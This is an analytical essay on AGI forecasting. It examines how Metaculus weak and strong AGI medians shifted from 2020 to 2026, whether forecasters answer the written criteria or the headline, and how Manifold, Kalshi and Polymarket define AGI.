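On 14 February 2026, before Astra existed, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, posted a tally of the conditions already met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with meeting the Turing test condition, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game. He repeated the tally on 10 March, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026).

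These are three different models, but the criteria require a single one. GPT-3 couldn't process an image of an exam page, and it scored below the threshold on WinoGrande. Mollick's broader point is more defensible than his list, because a recent model could probably meet the Winograd and SAT conditions by itself and has a fair chance of passing the Turing test. If the question is about Astra alone, two reasonable judges could rule as follows.

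| Condition | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Not met: Astra hasn't faced informed judges in 25-minute rounds | Met: an older model beat real people, and Astra is more capable |
| Winograd schemas | Unproven until someone publishes a score of 90% or more | Met: no serious doubt about the ability |
| SAT mathematics | Unproven until Astra sits a full section from page images | Met: GPT-4 was well above the mark in 2023 |
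| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Not met without a record of all 24 rooms and of what the model was given | Met, if the recording shows all the rooms: pausing is normal in Atari research |
| One unified system | Unproven: all the results must come from the same version of Astra | Met: one model can chat, read exam pages and play games |

The lenient judge would resolve the question to a date in September 2026, either the 3rd, when OpenAI released Astra, or the day Krug's run became public. The crowd's lower quartile was 23 September, so forecasters had given less than a one-in-four chance to a resolution date as early as the 3rd. The strict judge would leave the question open.

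The lenient ruling is closer to what Anthony set out to measure, and the gaps in the evidence on Winograd schemas and the SAT almost certainly reflect missing documentation rather than missing ability. On the Turing test, however, Metaculus administrators would find it hard to accept Astra based on five-minute chats between students and GPT-4.5. A proper final would take four judges, four volunteers and an afternoon. That is little effort for a question with 1,800 forecasters, but no company or researcher has much to gain from organising one.

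## How have the crowd's dates moved since 2020?

The median for weak AGI was about 2050 when the question opened in January 2020. By spring 2023 it had fallen to January 2026. For the next three years it stayed roughly two to three years in the future, and in the summer of 2026 it dropped to about 13 months away. The strong question started later and fell even further.

The early figures below come from Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) and the comments under it, The Decoder's news report *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (spring 2023), and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Those from November 2024 onwards come from copies of the Metaculus pages. "By" before a date means the forecast may be somewhat older.

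| Date of forecast | Weak AGI median | Weak AGI quartiles | Strong AGI median | Strong AGI quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – | – | – |
| Autumn 2020 | 2032 | – | about 2070 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | – | – |
| Early spring 2022 | October 2042 | – | mid-2057 | – |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – | – | – |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | – | October 2031 | – |
| November 2024 | 21 October 2027 | Dec 2025 – Mar 2032 | 31 July 2032 | – |
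| By 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | Sep 2025 – Oct 2029 | – | – |
| By 22 February 2025 | – | – | 4 April 2030 | Oct 2026 – Apr 2038 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | Dec 2025 – May 2030 | – | – |
| By 9 August 2025 | – | – | July 2032 | Nov 2027 – Dec 2041 |
| By 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | Jan 2026 – Jun 2030 | – | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | June 2033 | Oct 2028 – Jun 2045 |
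| 26 February 2026 | – | – | April 2033 | – |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | Nov 2026 – Mar 2032 | February 2033 | Mar 2029 – Jun 2041 |
| By 26 July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | Sep 2026 – Nov 2029 | 8 November 2030 | Mar 2028 – Oct 2036 |

Search engines sometimes keep an old version of a page under a new date, so the number of forecasters is a useful check on when a forecast was made. One copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* is dated September 2025 and has a median of 12 November 2027 from 1,516 forecasters. But the question already had 1,663 forecasters in July 2025, so the forecast is probably from autumn 2024. Similarly, a copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* is dated October 2025 but has a median of 29 November 2031 from only 1,421 forecasters, so that forecast must be from before February 2025.

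The last row needs a similar correction, because the medians on the October 2026 copy of Metaculus match those of late July. A median that gives so much weight to recent forecasts would be unlikely to stay the same for three months, so the figures almost certainly date from July or slightly earlier. The lower quartile, 23 September 2026, had already passed by October but was still two months away in late July.

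### What happened around the large moves

The first fall, from about 2050 to 2032, took about seven months. The obvious explanation is GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, but the small number of forecasters could also explain it. The question had only about 20 at first, according to The Decoder, and a median of 20 guesses can move by decades when a few more people join.

The median then rose again, to 2047 by October 2021. Greg Colbourn, who gave these figures in a comment on Leong's post, wondered whether forecasters were reacting to the absence of a GPT-4. The move to a later date is strange, given that one commenter in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a 2023 LessWrong discussion, recalled 2021 as a year of strong evidence that larger models kept getting better.

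In April 2022 the weak median fell by six years, to 2036. Leong credited recent research papers, and Colbourn suggested that people saw PaLM, Google's newly announced large language model, as the equivalent of GPT-4. PaLM's timing fits the weak question better than the strong one. On a chart in the LessWrong discussion, the strong median seems to change direction in about December 2021, before PaLM and the other well-known models of that spring. Another commenter thought the data were too noisy to identify a month, and suggested that forecasters may have noticed chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

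The weak median fell by another ten years between April 2022 and spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. The Decoder wrote that advances in language models were "probably" the reason, and it's hard to say more without knowing what individual forecasters were thinking. The median moved nearly 17 years in total, from October 2042 to January 2026, and at least six of those years came off before ChatGPT's release. Still, a public release could move people who had ignored the papers. One LessWrong commenter argued that most people couldn't tell a working system from hype until they could try it themselves.

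In late 2024, the median on Metaculus's weak AGI question had a smaller but very quick fall, from 21 October 2027 in mid-to-late November to 11 December 2026 by 21 December. The cause may have been o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, whose full version came out on 5 December. Its much stronger successor, o3, is a less likely cause because OpenAI announced it only on 20 December.

Both dates moved later in 2025. The strong question's median went from 4 April 2030 in a February copy of Metaculus to July 2032 in a copy from 9 August. GPT-5 disappointed many users, but it came out on 7 August, only two days before the second copy, so it can't explain most of the move.

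The drop in the summer of 2026 is the hardest to match to an event. On 20 June, Metaculus had a median of June 2028 for weak AGI and February 2033 for strong AGI. Within about five weeks, the weak median had moved earlier by nearly ten months and the strong one by 27 months. Forecasters did have plenty of news to catch up on. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters on a panel he belonged to had expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by December, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

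People who follow this evidence closely changed their forecasts much less over the summer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* on 16 August that their own forecasts had become only slightly earlier. The shift on Metaculus is therefore more likely to reflect a late reaction by the crowd, or a change in who was forecasting, than a single discovery in July, though this is still a guess.

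### Why the date slips when nothing happens

A median can move later without anybody becoming more pessimistic. Suppose forecasters think weak AGI has the same chance, p, of arriving in each coming month. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after m months is (1 − p)^m, and the median is the point where this reaches one half:

m = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p)

On 18 July 2025, Metaculus's median forecast for weak AGI was 2 May 2027, about 21 months away. That corresponds to a 3.2% chance of weak AGI arriving in any given month, provided it hasn't arrived already. If 11 months pass without weak AGI and forecasters still give it a 3.2% chance each month, the median is still 21 months away, so its date has moved 11 months later, or one day for each day that passed.

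Between 18 July 2025 and 20 June 2026, a period of 337 days, the actual median moved 418 days later. If the monthly chance had stayed constant, the median would still have moved 337 days later as time passed. Only the remaining 81 days might reflect pessimism, and the implied monthly chance fell only from 3.2% to 2.8%.

Those 81 days came from a period of about two months in 2025. A copy of Metaculus from the end of August shows a median of 19 April 2027, slightly earlier than in July. By 30 October, the median on Anthony's question had moved six months later, to 17 October 2027. Over the next 233 days it moved another 250 days later, almost exactly the one day per day that a constant chance of arrival predicts.

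The constant chance is a simplification. With p at 3.2%, the quartiles in July 2025 would have been about 9 and 43 months away. They were about 5 and 58 months away, because the crowd included some people who expected weak AGI almost immediately and others who expected a long wait. Each month without weak AGI is evidence against the first group's forecasts, so the median of such a crowd should move later by more than a day per day.

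Rough linear interpolation between the crowd's July 2025 quartiles gives about a 34% chance of weak AGI by 20 June 2026. Half of the remaining 66% fell before about May 2029, so that would have been the new median if weak AGI hadn't arrived by then and the forecast had otherwise stayed the same. The actual median was June 2028, 11 months earlier. This suggests the crowd became more optimistic over the year, even though its median date moved later.

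May 2029 is probably too late, though, because Metaculus can settle the question with a past date. A forecaster who suspected that some system had already qualified had no reason to rule out early 2026. Passing time could explain the whole slip, but forecasters probably didn't become a full 11 months more optimistic apart from that effect.

A forecast date doesn't have to slip as time passes. Someone who expects steady progress towards a known finish, as with a bridge under construction, has no reason to move the date just because the bridge isn't open yet. Passing time also can't explain why the median on the strong AGI question moved 27 months later in around six months during 2025. Between October 2025 and June 2026 the median moved four months earlier, whereas a constant chance of arrival would have moved it nearly eight months later. Relative to that baseline, forecasters became more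 optimistic about strong AGI by about a year, although the chart looks almost flat over that period.

### New opinions or new people

The dates may also have moved because new forecasters joined, even if few existing ones changed their minds. Basil Halperin raised this possibility in a comment on Leong's post in April 2022, noting that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month. Another commenter, AllAmericanBreakfast, counted about 60 new forecasters in a few days and suspected that excitement about the new papers had drawn them in.

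Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which makes the median very sensitive to newcomers. Under its current formula, the latest 56 or so forecasts out of 1,800 carry half the weight. If the 70 newcomers of spring 2022 were also the last 70 people to forecast, and Metaculus already used this formula, they would have had well over four-fifths of the weight. The median would then have fallen even if the earlier forecasters had kept their dates.

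The same thing could have happened in the other direction in 2025. The strong question gained 242 forecasters between the February and August copies, and if they were the last to forecast, they had about 95% of the weight. These shares are upper limits, since some earlier forecasters must have updated too, which would have reduced the newcomers' weight. Even so, the median can move a lot without a large change of opinion.

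It isn't clear who the newcomers were. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, thinks Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI. People who join because of an exciting release probably expect AGI sooner than people who don't join.

One way around the problem is to follow the same people over time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) tracks well-known forecasters and AI figures who gave at least two dated forecasts. Most of them moved to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, nearly all who updated in 2025 moved to later ones, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. The group is small, and the comparison depends on the post author's judgment of which definitions of AGI were similar enough. But the directions roughly match those of the Metaculus medians, so changes of mind surely explain much of the movement in the medians.

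In early 2026, close followers of AI moved their dates earlier, while the median on Metaculus's weak AGI question kept moving later by a day each day. The median date didn't fall until months later, during a burst of activity on the question. The question gained 52 comments in the nearly eight months before 20 June and another 65 by the time of the last saved copy. New or returning forecasters may have brought in views that close followers of AI had held since spring.

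Edits to the criteria explain much less. Our World in Data's copy of the weak question, dated March 2023, still includes the limit on SAT training data. The median had reached about January 2026 by then or soon afterwards, so the later removal of the limit can't have caused the long fall. Metaculus introduced an easier MMLU test for the strong question between February 2025 and February 2026, which should have brought the date forward. But the median at the end of that period was April 2033, according to Longterm Wiki, three years later than at the start.

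The weak question's change of name is harder to rule out as an influence, because anyone who forecasts from the headline would expect "weakly general" AI to come sooner than AGI. But the strong question's median fell by nearly 26 years in the year to spring 2023, even though that question had not been renamed "weak".

Forecasters may also copy each other. Metaculus shows the community prediction to anyone about to enter a forecast, and a newcomer with no strong opinion can pick a date nearby. AllAmericanBreakfast couldn't tell whether the forecasters who joined in 2022 had thought about the papers or were panicking and following the crowd. Copying can prolong a move, though it can't start one. If each person enters a date between the displayed median and their own estimate, a single piece of news produces a series of small moves in the same direction.

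### Were the earlier forecasts too slow to change?

A forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance today, and expects on average to give it 60% next year, should say 60% now. People who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability can't predict which way their own probabilities will move, because if they could, they would already have made the change. A long run of moves in one direction therefore suggests that each move was too small.

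Median dates need more careful interpretation than probabilities, because a median normally moves later as time passes without the event. If weak AGI has a 3.2% chance of arriving each month, there is a 97% chance that next month's median will be later than today's. Otherwise, weak AGI arrives and the question ends. A predictable drift towards later dates can therefore be rational, but a long run towards earlier dates is more suspicious.

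Predicted dates fell so steeply in 2022 and 2023 that people started to extrapolate the trend. In the LessWrong discussion, the author fitted a straight line to the median forecasts for strong AGI and found that they were moving earlier by 5.5 years per year. At that rate, the predicted date would match the current date on 9 October 2025. With only the forecasts since the start of 2022, the rate was 16 years per year and the match came on 31 October 2023. Both dates passed without strong AGI. The extrapolation depends heavily on its starting point, and knowing that a crowd has been slow to update doesn't tell you how much further it still has to move.

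Forecasters can also revise their forecasts in the same direction many times in a row without making a mistake. Todd says he was unsure in early 2025 whether AI would stay on the faster trend it had followed since 2024 or return to the slower one, and that many of his forecasts lay halfway between the two. A forecaster who gives each trend a 50% chance, and then sees three results in a row that are each twice as likely on the faster trend, should raise the probability of the faster trend to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. If the slower trend had been true, the revisions would mostly have gone the other way. We see only one history, so a run of revisions in the same direction is weak evidence that people were reasoning badly.

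Todd nevertheless thinks his early forecasts were too slow, and that he gave too little weight to the chance of further acceleration. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Misses like this are better evidence of slow updating than a run of earlier dates, because they compare the forecasts with what happened.

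The median date on Metaculus's weak AGI question fell 18 years in 2020, rose 15 by late 2021 and then fell 21 by spring 2023. If forecasters only updated too slowly, there would be fewer reversals this large. The swings of 2020 and 2021 look more like overreaction, or like noise from a small group. Slow updating is a more convincing explanation for 2022 and the first half of 2026, when the crowd followed other people who had already moved.

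Many specialists also seem to have updated late. In November 2026, METR, which measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded by forecasting that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's median had been around 2030. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the direction but complained that people should have made many of these updates months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. That's a little harsh, because an outside estimate based on internal data is better evidence than a company's description of itself. But a three-year jump after one report does suggest that Lifland had given the companies' statements very little weight.

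## Do forecasters answer the written criteria or the headline?

Some forecasters answer the written criteria and others probably answer the headline, but nobody knows how many do each. Metaculus scores everyone on the criteria, but forecasters enter only a probability curve over dates and never have to say what event they have in mind. The community prediction may therefore mix forecasts of when a system will pass the listed tests with forecasts of when AGI, as each forecaster imagines it, will arrive.

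In an invented crowd of ten forecasters, six have read the criteria and expect a system to pass the tests in 2027, 2027, 2028, 2028, 2029 and 2030. The other four have read only the headline and enter 2033, 2035, 2038 and 2040. The median is 2028 for the first group and about 2036 for the second. The combined median falls between 2029 and 2030, which summarizes neither group's opinion well.

### The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

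Leong also posted *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where commenters discussed this problem. Leong gave the two dates without the criteria and wondered whether they were a "fire alarm" for AGI. Jonathan Yan asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft had already claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Erich Grunewald replied that the question was a forecast of specific criteria, and quoted them. David Mathers added that some people were forecasting on that definition. He thought the tests mattered little in themselves, and that people presumed passing them would correlate with what they really cared about, such as automating all labour or scientific research.

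In a later exchange on the forum, one user called the Metaculus dates (then 2027 and 2032) unreasonably early for the criteria, citing chatbots' refusals in a Turing test and the limit on SAT exams in the training data. The user concluded that forecasters were going by their feelings about AGI, and said they shouldn't do that on a site devoted to careful forecasting. The other side put more of the blame on the questions, arguing that the criteria matched neither AGI nor anything else obviously important.

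Forum users had complained about this before. One person had treated the weak question as a forecast of "transformative AI", a much more demanding idea, and apologised for not reading it carefully. Someone replied that this was mostly not the reader's fault, and that Metaculus should make the natural reading of a headline match the specification.

Some people do read the written criteria, as the traders who bet "no" on Manifold's weak AGI market because of *Montezuma's Revenge* obviously did. But we can't infer much about the other 1,800 forecasters from a few careful commenters.

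### Criteria that are too easy and too hard

Most of the tests in the two Metaculus questions would take a person no more than a few hours. Many jobs involve projects that last for weeks, during which instructions change and workers have to notice and fix mistakes. The questions could therefore resolve before AI can do those jobs.

The condition about a unified system doesn't fully prevent this. A developer could train a single network on Winograd schemas, SAT problems and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and it might explain its answers well enough without being much use for anything else.

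The small market on whether the strong question is too weak lets traders bet directly on this kind of mismatch. It will resolve after the Metaculus question does, based on whether the market's creator finds it absurd to call the system that met the criteria AGI. The creator's rough standard, listed on Manifold, is whether anything fundamental would stop the system from running a company, developing medicines, going to the moon or fighting a war.

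Criteria can also be too hard to meet for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A question could resolve late because of refusals in the Turing test, the discontinued Loebner Prize or the model car.

Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, defined AGI as an AI that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts. The AI would pass if at least half the judges rated it as more human than at least a third of the human participants. The group acknowledged that judges might still be able to tell that an AI was not human long after it had become very capable and economically valuable.

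The two errors shift the date in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The strong question could resolve years before or after AI takes over most office work, depending on whether robotics or reliability on long projects improves first.

### Checking the dates with arithmetic

If forecasters ignore the criteria, their answers may break the rules of probability. A system that has to pass four tests can't be more likely to arrive by some date than a system that passes the least likely of the four. If the tests have probabilities p₁ to p₄, then:

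max(0, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ − 3) ≤ P(all four) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄)

Suppose each of the four tests has an 80% chance of being passed by the end of 2028. If the same advance would bring success on all of them, the joint chance could be as high as 80%. If the four 20% chances of failure never overlap, they add up to 80%, which leaves only a 20% chance of passing all four. If the tests are independent, the joint chance is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The true figure is probably higher than 41%, because progress on one test tends to help with the others. But a different system might pass each test, and the criteria require one system to pass all four.

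For the same reason, the median date for the whole question should usually be later than the median for any single test. With four independent and equally likely tests, the chance of passing all four reaches 50% only when each test has an 84% chance of being passed.

In December 2024, the median on Anthony's weak AGI question was 30 May 2027 and the lower quartile was 29 October 2025. A straight line between those points gives about a 28% chance of weak AGI by the start of 2026. Two days later, Metaculus still showed 60% for a silver-standard Turing test by 2026. The forecasts pass the check, since 28% is below 60%. Together, they imply that if a program had passed the Turing test by then, there was a little under a 50% chance that one system had also met all the other conditions. However, the Turing question had already closed, so its 60% was an older forecast. With a copy of Anthony's question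 that has 50 more forecasters, probably from early 2025, the 28% rises to about 32%, still well below 60%.

The video game test allows only a looser comparison. On the day of the first weak AGI forecast, the Metaculus median date for an AI that could learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 30 minutes was 27 July 2025. That time limit is much stricter than the weak question's 100 hours, but a specialised program could qualify.

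More dates can be compared for late October 2025. The game date appears in the list of related questions beside Metaculus' *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024). The robotics dates appear beside Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), which is about a robot that can change a baby's nappy.

| Subject of the Metaculus question | Use in this check | Median |
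|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | All four weak tests | 17 October 2027 |
| Learning *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 30 minutes | Game test | 28 February 2026 |
| Strong AGI | All four strong tests | June 2033 |
| Long, informed, adversarial Turing test | Conversation test | 10 May 2029 |
| Building with LEGO as well as a kindergartner | Robotics test, probably easier | 30 March 2027 |
| A reliable and general household robot | Robotics test, probably harder | August 2032 |

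Both AGI questions have later medians than their parts, as they should. The probabilities are also consistent. The crowd gave a 50% chance that an AI would pass the adversarial Turing test by 10 May 2029, and its quartiles for the LEGO question imply about 69% by the same date. The chance of both must be between 19% and 50%, and would be about 35% if they were independent. The strong AGI forecast implied about 28% by that date. A figure below 35% is reasonable because strong AGI also requires passing the programming and knowledge tests, and building a model car may be harder than building with LEGO.

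So the crowd passes this check, but the check can only catch dates that are too early. Someone who ignores the criteria and enters 2040 because real AGI seems far away will also pass. The check also relies on the forecasts for the individual tests, and people can judge those by their headlines too.

A forecast from spring 2023 is harder to defend. The crowd gave weak AGI a 25% chance by July 2024, so it should have given at least 25% to a program of Loebner silver standard by then. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* called this hard to imagine, arguing that the Turing test was the hardest of the four criteria because it was the only one with an opponent. One participant in the discussion calculated from GPT-4's training and testing time that OpenAI couldn't release even GPT-5 before about September 2024. Forecasters may have expected an easier Turing test than the criteria describe,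 or they may not have been thinking about the test at all.

If the Turing test was the hardest of the four tests, a system that passed it should already have met the other conditions. But the 41 people who answered Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) expected AGI to take another 1.3 years. They may have thought the game would take longer, or they may have meant more by AGI than passing the four tests.

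### Superintelligence before general AI

The crowd also seemed to expect superintelligence ten months before the first "general" AI system. Adding the 28.1-month wait for superintelligence to the October 2026 median for weak AGI gives January 2030, while Metaculus's median for strong AGI was November 2030.

The forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* described an earlier version of this. The gap between the weak and strong medians was then about 57 months, while the median wait in the superintelligence question was about 26 months.

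Some of the discrepancy may come from the way medians work. One reply to the post pointed out that the median of a difference need not equal the difference of the medians, even if every forecaster is consistent. Here is an invented example:

| Forecaster | Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2026 | 2033 | 7 years |
| Eli | 2028 | 2030 | 2 years |
| Farah | 2032 | 2034 | 2 years |
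| Median | 2028 | 2033 | 2 years |

The median forecasts for the two dates are five years apart, but the median forecast for the wait between them is two years. Other replies suggested that different people answer each question, that forecasters forget to update their answers, or that the rewards are too small for anyone to correct the mismatch. The superintelligence question also has far fewer forecasters than the other two.

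Still, this is the best evidence in the Metaculus numbers that people answer the headline. A system that can pass a maths exam and explore a video game isn't obviously 28 months from superintelligence. A wait that short makes more sense if forecasters imagine a weak AGI that can already do AI research. The forecasts could fit the written criteria, because a superintelligence with no suitable robot would fail the model-car test, but I doubt most forecasters had that in mind.

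### Forecasting the judge

An early date doesn't prove that forecasters ignored the criteria, because they may expect a lenient ruling. Suppose everyone has read the criteria, and there is a 30% chance that some system meets a strict reading by the end of 2027 and a further 50% chance that one meets only a lenient reading. If the judge is 60% likely to be lenient, the chance of a "yes" is 30% plus 60% of 50%, or 60%, which is twice the chance of a strict pass.

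The dispute over SAT exams supports this defence. The forum user gave two reasons for calling the dates unreasonable, and one was the limit on training data, which Metaculus later removed. Forecasters who had assumed that nobody would enforce the limit turned out to be right. The strong question also leaves administrators to decide whether a Turing test was well designed, so forecasters have to guess the administrators' standards.

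Traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued about how the market should resolve. One thought it should stay open if its requirements for what had to happen before the Olympiad applied strictly. Another, who had just bet 5,000 mana on "yes" at 81% to 82%, worried that a prediction could come true in spirit but fail on the exact wording. At least part of the remaining doubt in that price was about how the market would be resolved, rather than whether an AI could do the mathematics.

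In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panel members forecast whether more than half of their panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median date was 2050. Because the panel's opinion is itself the criterion, the ruling can't conflict with it, but the answer depends on how the panel's idea of AGI changes over the years.

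### Experiments with wording

Researchers could measure the effect of a headline directly by giving randomly assigned groups of forecasters the same criteria under different titles, or the same title with different criteria. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with AGI questions on Metaculus, Manifold or a similar platform.

The closest evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Random groups received different versions of a question about machines outperforming people at everything. One version was about machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other was about machines that could do the same for every *occupation*.

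| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast dates for tasks and for occupations were 69 years apart, though they ought to be close because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had also found a gap of more than 60 years.

The wording of the definition may not explain all of the difference. Only the version about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before forecasting full automation, people who got the version about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away.

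Grace and colleagues also suspected that some respondents took full automation to mean that employers had adopted the machines, although both versions of the question told them to consider only what was feasible. If so, these researchers answered a different question with the definition in front of them. Metaculus forecasters may do better because they have more practice with exact terms and are scored on following them, but the survey makes it hard to assume that they all do.

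The answer format also affected the forecasts. Some researchers gave the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. A Metaculus date question and a yes/no market on "AGI by 2030" might therefore disagree even with identical criteria.

### How the dates lose their conditions

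News reports of forecasts often leave out the criteria. In April 2026, TechBullion (2026) reported that Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Those dates fit the strong question, but the article didn't mention the model car, the programming problems or any other condition. It presented the fall in the date as a change in the "median expert estimate", although anyone can forecast on Metaculus. Its section on the lack of an agreed definition of AGI described frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind but left out the definition behind its main forecast. The article also gave 2040 as the researchers' 50% date in the 2023 survey. The correct date is 2047 for tasks, and the article omitted the 2116 date for occupations.

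A table in ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (March 2026) defined AGI as AI that matches or surpasses human cognitive abilities "across virtually all tasks". The same table gave the Metaculus date for strong AGI as about November 2033. A reader would naturally conclude that forecasters expected AI to match people at virtually everything by then, but the date was for passing four particular tests.

Even an article that explains the conditions can have a misleading title. The Decoder described the tests in its 2023 report on the weak question but promised "human-like AI by 2026" in the headline.

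The same mistake appears in research reports. One stated that Metaculus forecasters expected AI to be better than humans at all relevant tasks by 2042. When a reader asked how that followed from the resolution criteria, the writer replied that they had thought this was what AGI meant, and asked whether to change the text.

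## How do other platforms define AGI, and how far apart are their forecasts?

Other platforms decide when AGI has arrived by a hard Turing test, expert opinion, a company's announcement or a panel's vote. Their forecasts are decades apart. In the first half of 2026, traders on Kalshi saw a 71% chance that some company would announce AGI before 2030, while a panel of AI experts gave a median date of 2050.

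### Manifold's Turing test

Manifold's most prominent AGI forecast is the year on the countdown clock on its AI page. It comes from *AGI when*, a market that resolves to the year in which an AI exists that could pass a "high quality" two-hour adversarial Turing test. The market's description cites two sources of possible criteria: the Metaculus question on a long, adversarial Turing test and a public bet between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Manifold describes its criteria as a draft. One trader took "high quality" to mean AI experts as judges, people with science doctorates as the human participants, and hours for each interview.

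A copy of the page from 7 March 2026 shows an expected year of 2036, and a copy dated 9 May shows 2046. The copy dated May is probably an older version saved under a newer date, because it lacks several comments from early 2026 that are in the March copy. The traders' forecast may therefore not have moved ten years later in those two months.

The year Manifold displays is also a probability-weighted average, although the market's description says the aim is to find the community's median. One trader noticed that the page showed 2031 when the years from 2025 to 2029 had 62% of the probability. The median was therefore 2029 or earlier, at least two years before the displayed date.

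The last year on the scale, 2049, also affects the average. Traders treat it as "2049 or later", so someone who expects AGI in 2100 counts as expecting it in 2049, which makes the average too early. But 2049 is so far from the years most traders favour that small bets on it change the average a lot. Moving ten percentage points of probability from 2029 to 2049 moves the average two years later but may not change the median.

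If no year counts as later than 2049, an average of 2046 puts a limit on p, the chance that traders gave to AGI by the end of 2034:

2046 ≤ 2034p + 2049(1 − p), so p ≤ 20%

With an average of 2036, p could be as high as 87%. The same traders probably didn't change their minds that much in either direction, and thin trading could explain a lot of the difference. About 1,100 people have traded in the market, but their bets are spread over some 25 years, each with its own price. In another Manifold market on AGI, a single bet of 4,000 mana cut the probability from 10% to 5%.

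In late 2025, The Information reported that Manifold traders saw even odds of AGI arriving before or after 2036. If the reporter took that year from this market, it was an average, and the year with even odds was probably earlier.

Some traders also doubt that the test measures AGI. One sold his shares in early 2026 because someone would have to organise the test and build a leading model that would deceive the judges. He expected this to delay an answer by years, regardless of what AI could do by then.

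### When people decide without a test

The Manifold market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 stood at 29% in a copy from March 2025. Its creator would resolve it according to his own view and that of most industry experts. The Metaculus weak AGI question implied a similar probability at about that time, between 28% and 32%. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the two questions had different criteria.

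The market's creator expected AI to reach weak AGI in time, but he bet "no" because he doubted that the experts would recognise it. His bet was therefore a forecast of expert opinion. He also stood to gain from his own ruling. Another trader objected that industry experts would exaggerate, and compared relying on them to asking car salesmen how good the car is.

Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* had the same deadline but stood at only 5% in April 2025. It defined AGI as an AI that could handle any intellectual task a person can, and that learned quickly and from experience. It was part of a series with a market for almost every year into the 2040s, whose creator had deleted their account.

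That left traders to work out what the definition meant. A user called dreev suggested adopting the criteria of the high-quality Turing test market. Opponents replied that AI companies try to stop their models from deceiving people, so a model would pass the test only a year or two after AGI arrived, and that many humans would fail it as well. Several people preferred a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can join video calls, write code and do anything else a remote employee does online. One trader thought even this was too easy, because such a worker might do the job without learning from experience. Traders disagreed about whether keeping extensive notes would count as learning from experience or whether a model would have to retrain itself constantly.

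Another trader wanted to cancel the whole series and return everyone's mana. Others objected that traders would lose profits they had made years earlier. Nearly everyone proposing a rule had bet on the result, including dreev, who said he had bet heavily on "no" and might be biased. One trader asked for moderators who held no position in any of the markets.

### Contracts on a company's announcement

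Kalshi and Polymarket avoid this kind of argument by tying their AGI contracts to company announcements. Kalshi's contract on OpenAI, reproduced in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, pays out "if OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI" by the deadline, and Kalshi uses only OpenAI as its source for checking this. In early April 2026, the contract's prices implied a 15% chance of such an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

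Polymarket's contract pays out if "OpenAI or an official representative of the company announces that it has created" AGI by the end of 2026. The main source is official information from OpenAI, but Polymarket also accepts a consensus of credible reporting. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) gave the contract's rules a C for clarity because they don't say what happens if the sources conflict. The price on 3 June was 12%.

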